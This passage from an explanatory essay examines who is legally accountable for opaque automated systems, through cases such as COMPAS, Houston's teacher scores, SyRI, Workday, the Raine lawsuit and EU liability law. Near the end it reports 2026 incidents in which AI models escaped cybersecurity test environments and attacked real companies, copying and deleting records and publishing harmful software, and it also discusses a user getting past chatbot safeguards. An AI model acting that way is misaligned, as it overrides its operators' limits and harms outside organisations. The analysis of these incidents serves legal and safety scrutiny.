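The secrecy also left unresolved a dispute about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, whichever side was right. It also held that Loomis had not proved by clear and convincing evidence that the sentencing judge had relied on gender.

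The court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They cannot use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that include a score must also warn judges that the method is secret, that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

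None of this changed Loomis's sentence. The sentencing judge said afterwards that it would have been the same without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged it if the judge had never mentioned the scores. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

Written warnings may not be enough. The report on Loomis included a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone, but the judge still mentioned them when he ruled out probation. He later said they made no difference, which is hard to test. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial were also free to ignore the model's advice, and biased predictions still made them less accurate.

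Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a "significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked but got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson thought the judges could have read the brief and taken the company's financial interest into account. She did not suggest that Northpointe was willing to reveal the weights.

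### Teachers who could not check their scores

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. The program compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

teacher's rating = estimated effect on test scores / standard error.

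A rating below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. Dividing an estimated effect of −4 points by a standard error of 2.01 gave a rating of −1.99, while a standard error of 1.99 gave −2.01. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between two such ratings, but they fell into different categories. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract.

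SAS kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district never checked the scores it received. A teacher got general descriptions of the method and a list of the students linked to her. The teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher would, and he still couldn't reproduce the scores. Even a known mistake was hard to correct, because the district would have had to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

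In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss the teachers' union's claim that the district had denied teachers due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He decided that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. He relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers whose employer dismissed them for using drugs after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute.

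The judge used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data, and he did not ask for an explanation of why a teacher was ineffective. The teachers also argued that the method was too unreliable to be a rational way to judge them, but he rejected that claim because the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". So the constitution might allow a district to fire teachers based on a poor measure, provided the teachers could check the calculation. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, but if they made a fair procedure impossible, the district would have to give up its policy.

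The case never reached trial. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test, and to pay $237,000 in legal fees and expenses. The union said this ended the practice in Houston, because no contractor was able and willing to meet the court's standard. The union's president said the district had ended the contracts of 12 members over low scores. The settlement came too late for them. All 12 had resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through termination proceedings, and the lawsuit had not asked for damages.

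Houston's lawyers argued that the score was only one factor, and much the same argument had succeeded in Wisconsin. The judge did not believe them. The district's documents set a target for removing teachers with low scores, and some of its letters gave those scores as the reason for dismissal. An employer that put less in writing might have won. Kroll's advice to examine the records behind a system worked in this case because the district had kept records that showed how it used the scores.

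### A system the Dutch judges could not verify

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, combined records from Dutch tax, benefit and other authorities to look for possible fraud. It awarded points for certain indicators and reported people whose total passed a cut-off. The law allowed 17 categories of data, which together covered almost any kind of personal information. A report could stay on file for two years, and officials had no duty to tell the person about it.

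The government refused to disclose the indicators or the risk model because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree and did not learn from data. The Hague District Court (2020) said it could not tell whether this description was correct. For the purposes of the case, it assumed that the government was not using deep learning, but noted that the law allowed it.

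The European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to interfere with private life only if this is necessary and proportionate. The judges accepted that welfare fraud was serious enough to justify some interference. But without seeing the indicators or how officials had validated them, they could not conclude that the law struck a fair balance. They held that the SyRI legislation violated the Convention.

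The judges reached this conclusion without finding that SyRI had wrongly reported anyone or that it discriminated. The government had used it only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would link people to fraud because of low income or a migrant background. They could not tell whether officials had dealt with that risk, because nobody outside the government could examine the model.

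The law might have survived even if the government had kept the model secret. The judges wrote that other legal safeguards could have made up for the lack of insight into the model, and they criticised the absence of an independent review before each project. The existing advisory group consisted of agencies that had an interest in catching fraud. An independent inspector could have examined the indicators without revealing them to people who wanted to evade them, so the government's fear of evasion was a poor reason to refuse all outside scrutiny.

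The court could hear the case only because campaign groups were able to sue in the general interest. It turned away two individual claimants because they had no facts to suggest that SyRI had processed their data. The law did not require anyone to tell them if it had. They could have asked to see the register of risk reports, but it would not have shown whether SyRI had processed their data without producing a report.

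The Dutch judges knew little more about SyRI's model than the Wisconsin judges knew about COMPAS. The cases differed mainly in who had to prove what. Loomis had to show that the judge's use of the score had violated his rights, which secrecy made harder. In the Dutch case, the government had to justify a law that interfered with everyone's rights, so secrecy weakened its defense. The Wisconsin court could also uphold Loomis's sentence because the judge had given other reasons for it, whereas the Hague court had to assess a whole system, and nothing in the record besides the undisclosed model could show that the system was proportionate.

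### The European right to an explanation

The customer in the Vienna phone-contract dispute had already won once before her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In October 2019, an Austrian federal court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not properly explained her credit score or justified its refusal to do so. The ruling became final, but the city authorities who had to enforce it decided that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing more. She had to go to court again. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after her first victory, and the case then returned to the court in Vienna.

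EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The word used for "meaningful" has different senses in different official languages. The French and Dutch words emphasize usefulness, the Romanian relevance, and the Spanish and Polish importance. The English and German words can also mean that the information should be easy to understand. The court decided that these meanings complement one another, so the information a company provides must be relevant and useful as well as easy to understand.

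The same law gives people the right to contest these automated decisions, and the court reasoned that they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons for them. Neither the formula nor a list of every calculation is enough, because the customer needs to know which of her data the company used and how. The company can't avoid this duty by saying that its system is complicated.

If the Vienna court confirms that the good score Dun & Bradstreet sent the customer differed from the one that led the phone company to refuse her, she is entitled to see the profile the phone company received and to an explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet produced it. This makes it harder for a company to reassure customers by explaining a calculation that did not determine the decision.

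An Austrian statute generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not permit such a general rule. The regulator or court that sees the disputed material must weigh the interests case by case, and the person cannot be left with no information at all. The same procedure applies to data about other people, such as the scores that the Vienna court's expert wanted for comparison.

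The Houston teachers needed more detail than the Vienna customer, because a plain description of EVAAS would not have let them find an error in a score. The customer could not have used the full code without an expert.

The right to an explanation in data protection law covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". The Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, holding that a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But a company can still argue that one of its employees made a real choice.

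Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases. When an organisation bases a decision with serious effects on the output of a high-risk AI system, the person affected can ask it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding who gets welfare benefits. Someone refused a loan could ask how the loan officer had used the model's recommendation. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

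Under the original Act, Article 86 was to take effect in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments agreed in 2026, postponed the main duties for these kinds of high-risk systems until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendments do not appear to postpone it. However, Article 86 depends on the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which are in the postponed part. It is therefore unclear whether a refused borrower can use Article 86 yet.

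### When the lender writes the reasons

American lenders' duty to give refused borrowers the principal reasons is more specific than either of these European rights. Congress wrote it into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act long before lenders used machine learning, and neither the Act nor its regulation makes an exception for models that the lender can't understand. The CFPB has withdrawn its circular on complex models, but the duty still applies.

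In practice, a lender with a complex model can comply only by producing a post-hoc explanation. The lender benefits from giving reasons that the borrower will accept and that will not support a discrimination claim. Bordt and colleagues' objection to post-hoc explanations between opposing parties applies here because the lender also chooses both the model and the method of explaining it.

A refusal notice has some legal value even if the borrower doesn't trust it. She can sue if the reasons are false, and the court can order the lender to produce its records. The Act lets her claim her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. That may not be enough to pay an expert to examine a complicated model, so a borrower who was refused a small loan will probably depend on a class action or on a regulator like the one in Massachusetts that settled with Earnest.

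### Suing over the results

Some claims do not require anyone to explain an individual decision. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for other companies. Mobley, who is black, over 40 and disabled, says employers using the software rejected him 80 to 100 times, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his claims about the software's effects proceed.

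His own rejections would not prove much. If an applicant like him had a 2 per cent chance of success each time, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of 100 rejections in a row. To show that the software works against older people, the plaintiffs have to compare large groups. Suppose it advances 30 per cent of younger applicants and 24 per cent of older ones. With 100 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but with 10,000 in each, it would be more than nine times its standard error, and chance would be a very poor explanation.

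The plaintiffs therefore benefit from suing together. In May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for a collective action over age discrimination. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that she did so because the members were "alike in the central way that matters". Workday's software had sorted and ranked all of them. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government) says this allowed Mobley to notify people in a similar position and invite them to join. Workday can challenge the decision after both sides exchange evidence.

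Plaintiffs in these cases can force a company to justify its model without having to explain how the model works. Under the main federal law on race and sex discrimination in employment, plaintiffs must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, which is difficult if the employer can't say what the software looks for.

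Workday says that its software considers only job qualifications, never race, age or disability, and that it does not make hiring decisions. Even if the software never considers those traits directly, a claim based on results could still succeed, because a model can rely on proxies for them. In June 2026, Lin allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*.

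Workday's other defence is a version of the problem of many hands, since an applicant may not be able to tell whether the employer or the software rejected her. Lin's 2024 ruling let Mobley argue that Workday acts as the employers' agent and can itself be liable. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, says Lin did so partly to avoid a loophole that would leave nobody liable. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley's argument, but it later deleted guidance it had cited in his favour. The April 2025 presidential order against cases based on unequal results also applies to the commission, but not to private plaintiffs like Mobley.

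By June 2026, three years after Mobley sued, no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminates. That month, Lin let people who lived and applied for jobs outside California continue their claims under that state's law, because they alleged that Workday ran the software from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday had argued in January that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over unequal results, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. If other courts agree, older applicants could lose under that law even with strong statistical evidence.

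### When courts need the model explained

These cases suggest that the need to explain a model depends mostly on what someone is trying to prove. A person who says a decision about her was wrong usually needs to know how the model handled her data. A group complaining about a pattern of decisions can often rely on the results. A court deciding whether a public body is allowed to use a system at all may not need an explanation either, if the public body has to justify the system and can't.

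A model's opacity therefore doesn't prevent accountability when its owner has the burden of proof. London's argument that good results can justify an unexplained decision could also be compatible with this rule. The judges in the SyRI case had no error rates from independent testing. The Dutch government might have had a stronger case if it had let an independent body test the system and publish those rates, even if the indicators had stayed secret.

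However, if the burden is on the owner, a hospital might have to give up an accurate model because nobody could explain it, as London warned. Courts can reduce this risk by accepting good test results as well as explanations. They would then have to make sure that the tests were done honestly, which is the same problem that arises in auditing a provider that controls its own answers.

### Disputes that never reach a court

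These cases are poor evidence of how often automated decisions are wrong, because each required someone who knew a system was involved and could pay for a lawsuit or find someone who would. Loomis learned about COMPAS from his sentencing report. The Houston teachers had a union with more than 6,100 members. CNA reports that experts think lawsuits over hiring software are scarce partly because applicants don't know when employers use it.

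The share of cases that plaintiffs win is also a poor guide to how often lenders make wrong decisions. Suppose one lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year and another wrongly refuses 100. If both settle the claims they expect to lose and fight only the doubtful ones, each might win about half its trials. Someone who read only the judgments would think the two lenders were equally careful.

Judgments also miss changes that organisations make to avoid being sued or while a case is under way. Houston's school district ended its contract with SAS in 2016, the year before the ruling, but the judgment doesn't show whether the lawsuit was the reason. Published decisions also don't record how many employers read about the Houston or Workday cases and quietly dropped a similar system, or kept it and stopped writing down how they used it.

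## Who answers when a system is attacked or escapes its limits

In most of those court cases, the system did roughly what its owner intended. Responsibility is harder to assign when an attacker tricks a model, a user gets past its safeguards, or the model acts outside the limits its provider set. The provider can then blame the attacker or the user. It can also use the excuse Nissenbaum called "bugs", that everyone knows such systems sometimes fail.

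### A user who got past the safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, claiming that the chatbot was defectively designed, that its warnings were inadequate, and that OpenAI had been negligent. They called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" in their complaint, which is quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

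Futurism reports that OpenAI replied in November that Raine's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, to the extent that anyone could identify a cause. Its lawyers said ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get around its warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* lists the terms OpenAI relied on, which forbid people to bypass its protective measures, use ChatGPT for self-harm, or use it as a teenager without a parent's consent. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for what others post. It is unsettled whether that law covers text a company's own model writes.

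*OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The family's best evidence may be OpenAI's monitoring records. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), the company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. If those confidence scores were accurate, at least about 20 of the 23 flags would have been correct. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and ChatGPT's memory recorded that the teenager was 16.

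A provider that knows only that some users will get past its safeguards can say that it could not tell which ones. But if the complaint is right, OpenAI's systems had identified this user, his age and the danger he was in. His attempts to disguise his intentions would not explain why the company then let the conversations continue.

The records also help OpenAI, because the referrals to sources of help show the safeguards worked some of the time. The company says that Raine had a history of depression before he used ChatGPT and that the family quoted his chats selectively. It filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot judge whether the missing context changes much.

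In *Objection*, a commentary strongly critical of OpenAI, Orlins adds that in February 2025 the company removed self-harm from a published list of content ChatGPT was not allowed to engage with. If the family can prove this and show that it affected the chatbot's answers, they could base their case on a decision by OpenAI's staff without having to explain how the model worked.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI is liable for Raine's death. Seven more families sued the company in November 2025. A similar California suit, over a man who killed his mother and himself, has joined a dozen others in a combined proceeding, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

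A newer claim challenges the idea that safeguards are inevitably weak. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a schedule for coming off her medication. Her parents' lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules did not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but gave less weight to the guidance on medical advice. They argue that this shows OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard she needed, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. As of October 2026, OpenAI had not answered this claim in court. It could reply that a firm written rule may still fail in practice, as with ChatGPT's handling of copyrighted text.

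### Prompts written to get evidence

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles. It attached 100 examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced long passages almost word for word. In its motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI said the newspaper had "paid someone to hack" its products, and that exploiting a bug with deceptive prompts had taken tens of thousands of attempts. The Times replied it had only prompted the model with the opening words or sentences of its own articles.

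The strength of OpenAI's objection depends on what the Times is trying to prove. If the newspaper wants to show that OpenAI trained its models on Times articles, it hardly matters how unusual the prompts were, since a model is very unlikely to produce a long article word for word unless it learned from a copy. But if the newspaper wants to show that people use ChatGPT instead of subscribing, it needs to know how often ordinary users get such passages. If the Times needed 20,000 attempts to get its 100 examples, for instance, the success rate would be 0.5 per cent for people trying to get copied text, and it could be far lower for everyone else.

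In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein explained why he was letting the main copyright claims proceed. The Times and other publishers then asked for ordinary users' conversations, partly to answer the accusation of hacking. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. If one conversation in a million reproduced an article, a random sample of that size would contain about 20 of them. The order did not decide whether the copying was lawful.

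### How European law divides the risk

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) assigns some of these risks to manufacturers. They must compensate people for certain kinds of damage from defective products, including software, even if nobody proves that the manufacturer was careless. The Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December.

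Suppose an AI system controls a boiler in someone's home. A hacker feeds it false readings, and the boiler catches fire and injures the owner. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This could be impossible if nobody can explain what the system did with the readings, so the Directive gives her several kinds of help:

| Article | What it means for the boiler's owner |
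|---|---|
| 9 | If her claim is plausible, the court can make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, in a form she can understand |
| 10(2) | If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes a defect |
| 10(4) | If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely |
| 13(1) | The manufacturer cannot pay her less because a hacker also contributed to the damage |
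| 15 | The manufacturer cannot use its terms of service to limit her claim |

The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption, but it may need to understand its own system to do so. Suppose 100 owners bring similar claims, and in each case the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that a defect caused the fire. If a court accepts that as likely enough and the manufacturer cannot rebut it, the manufacturer will pay all 100 owners, although about 40 of the fires had another cause. If it could identify those 40, it would pay only the other 60 owners. At €100,000 per claim, its inability to explain the system would cost it about €4 million. Without the presumptions, a court that demanded firmer proof could reject all 100 claims, leaving about 60 owners uncompensated because the system was too opaque for them to prove the defect.

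Article 13(2) of the Directive allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. In a European case like Raine's, the provider could not use its terms of service to exclude liability, but it could still argue that the user partly caused the damage by getting past the safeguards. The court would then have to decide whether a distressed teenager's efforts to get around a warning count as fault.

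The Directive also allows only natural persons to claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. The boiler's owner can claim, but a borrower who is refused a loan and loses only money cannot. Neither can a newspaper, or a company whose systems an AI model has broken into.

Article 15 of the AI Act aims to prevent harm by requiring high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses and alter their outputs or performance, including by tampering with training data or using adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum score. Providers must choose measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, which leaves much open to dispute.

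A breach of Article 15 could also help an injured person win compensation. Under the Directive, a court presumes a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered. A claimant might therefore need to show only that the provider did not protect its system against a known type of attack. This won't help many people yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

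### Models that left their tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems, and the company added a fourth in September.

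Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

In Anthropic's tests, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left that access open.

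| Model | What it did | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine after trying and failing to abandon the test | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, then copied and deleted user records | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
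| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems | It identified a real company and ended the attack |

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. They learned of it only because Anthropic had kept transcripts, searched them and decided to tell the victims. The first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, missed the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other case as serious.

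### What Anthropic could reconstruct

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, arguing that the models had thought they were attacking a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this and admitted that it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The assessment tested the written reasoning in several ways. In the incident involving Mythos 5, the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, on its own. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as evidence of a real system, whereas the original model had clearly done so for about 1 per cent.

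The researchers also edited the record and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the harmful software. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45 per cent. If the model had acted outside the test only because it thought everything was simulated, those actions should have become much rarer. An unmistakable statement that the system was on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the software by the original route.

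The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7, which had written that its target was real but part of the exercise. Adding a notice that prohibited access reduced the share of runs in which the model acted against the target from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's apparent belief that it had permission seems to have influenced whether it acted.

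The tests also undermined the July report's most reassuring finding, that the newest model had stopped by itself. When researchers reran it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. If the chance were the same and independent for each further block of ten actions, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If the blocks were not independent, it might have continued much longer.

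Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to suit the task, and had acted recklessly by continuing when this could cause harm. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions or pursue goals beyond the task. It considered the incidents more severe than the behaviour it had reported before, but not a new kind of failure.

One interpretability tool describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the tool's description indicated that they were real. This might mean that the model internally represented something it did not write down, but such descriptions can include false details, and Anthropic treated the results as only weak evidence.

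The training records are more useful for deciding who was responsible. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for respecting boundaries, such as accepting failure when a task had become impossible. Anthropic released the other version, which staff found easier to use. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

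Anthropic still could not find a single root cause for the bias. But a forum can question the people who chose which version of the model to release, even if nobody fully understands that version. This supports Kroll's argument that records of human decisions can matter more than the model's calculations.

Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic, the company whose conduct is in question. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR can see other transcripts and interview staff, who may share confidential information. An outside check is especially important because Anthropic's explanation changed so much in six weeks.

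Anthropic also said in July that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although Irregular had built the test environments. It described this as part of a "blameless postmortem culture", the engineering practice of looking for causes without assigning fault. This practice is a sensible way to prevent further incidents, but it doesn't settle who owes the victims compensation.

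The configuration error does not explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

### The European Commission's inquiries

Anthropic and OpenAI told the European Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that the Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The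 companies' answers arrived on 24 November. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

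The companies may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase probably refers to planned trials, and these models reached the real world by accident. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that legal experts doubt the Act applies, while Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Article 55 duty to assess and reduce serious risks covers those that arise during development. If the exemption prevails, the Commission could be unable to penalise anyone, even with excellent evidence of what happened.

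### Which evidence established responsibility

The evidence in these disputes answers different questions, and some of it is much closer to establishing responsibility.

| Dispute | Most useful evidence so far | What is still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | Chat logs and OpenAI's records of flagged messages | Whether ChatGPT caused the death, and whether OpenAI should have intervened |
| New York Times | Copied passages, and a sample of ordinary users' chats | How often users receive copied text, and whether the copying was lawful |
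| Claude incidents | Transcripts, reruns with edited evidence, and training records | Why the models reasoned as they did, and whether the AI Act applies |
| Boiler fire under the Directive | A presumption, if a defect is likely | Whether the manufacturer can rebut it |

No one has established responsibility in any of the three real disputes by reading a model's internal activity. Logs have been more useful because they record what the system did and, in Raine's case, what the provider's monitoring detected. But the provider usually controls the logs. The Times needed a court order to get ordinary users' conversations, and the organisations whose systems Claude entered had to wait for Anthropic to contact them.

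Legal presumptions can work even when the logs are missing or nobody can interpret them, because they determine who loses the case if what happened remains unclear. This gives the manufacturer a reason to keep good records and understand its product.

### When known fragility is an excuse

Providers can reasonably say that nobody knows how to build a language model that resists every attack. Critics can reply that the provider knew this, so releasing the model was the fault. Taken literally, the critics' argument means that it is a fault to release almost any chatbot, including ones that help far more people than they harm. It also means that it is a fault to run safety tests, which have to take place before anyone knows how a model will behave.

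American negligence law offers a way to compare the two positions. Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a person is careless if she omits a precaution when

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss.

The right-hand side should include only the harm that the precaution would prevent. Suppose a chatbot contributes to ten serious injuries a year, each causing a loss of $1 million, and a new filter would cost $2 million a year. If the filter would prevent half the injuries, it would prevent $5 million in losses, and leaving it out looks careless. If users could get around it so easily that it would prevent only one injury in ten, it would prevent $1 million in losses, and leaving it out is easier to defend.

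Known fragility can therefore excuse a provider for omitting a safeguard that would barely work. But the provider also has to ask whether each other precaution would work, including those that limit the damage when the model fails. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, and checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet does not require a robust model. The Raine family can argue that OpenAI could have ended a conversation its own systems had repeatedly flagged, even if it could not stop every user from getting past ChatGPT's warnings. OpenAI could answer that automatic flags produce false alarms and that cutting someone off may also be dangerous. A court can weigh those arguments without deciding whether a perfectly safe chatbot is possible.

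Under the European Directive, a manufacturer that excuses a weakness by saying everyone knows about it gives up a defence. Article 11 exempts a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer would do better to argue that the product was not defective, because Article 7 defines a defect by the safety people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect complete resistance to attack. A court would then have to decide whether the public's expectations should fall because an entire industry sells fragile products. Article 7 also refers to safety requirements in law, so Article 15 of the AI Act could stop those expectations from falling too far.

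A manufacturer also remains responsible for software it can still update. If researchers publish a new attack a year after release and the manufacturer doesn't supply an update needed to keep the product safe, it cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale.

The incidents may also change what counts as carelessness, since, as Cooper and colleagues note, a bug once considered inevitable can come to be seen as negligence. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody expected a model to leave a cybersecurity test and attack a real company, but that argument is much weaker now. Even for earlier incidents, it matters why the developer did not know. Anthropic's first known incident took place in January, and the transcript was in its records for seven months before anyone identified it. The Directive would not cover that intrusion, but it offers a useful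 test for ignorance, which is whether anyone could have discovered the defect. Under that test, a manufacturer that had the evidence but never looked at it would still be liable.
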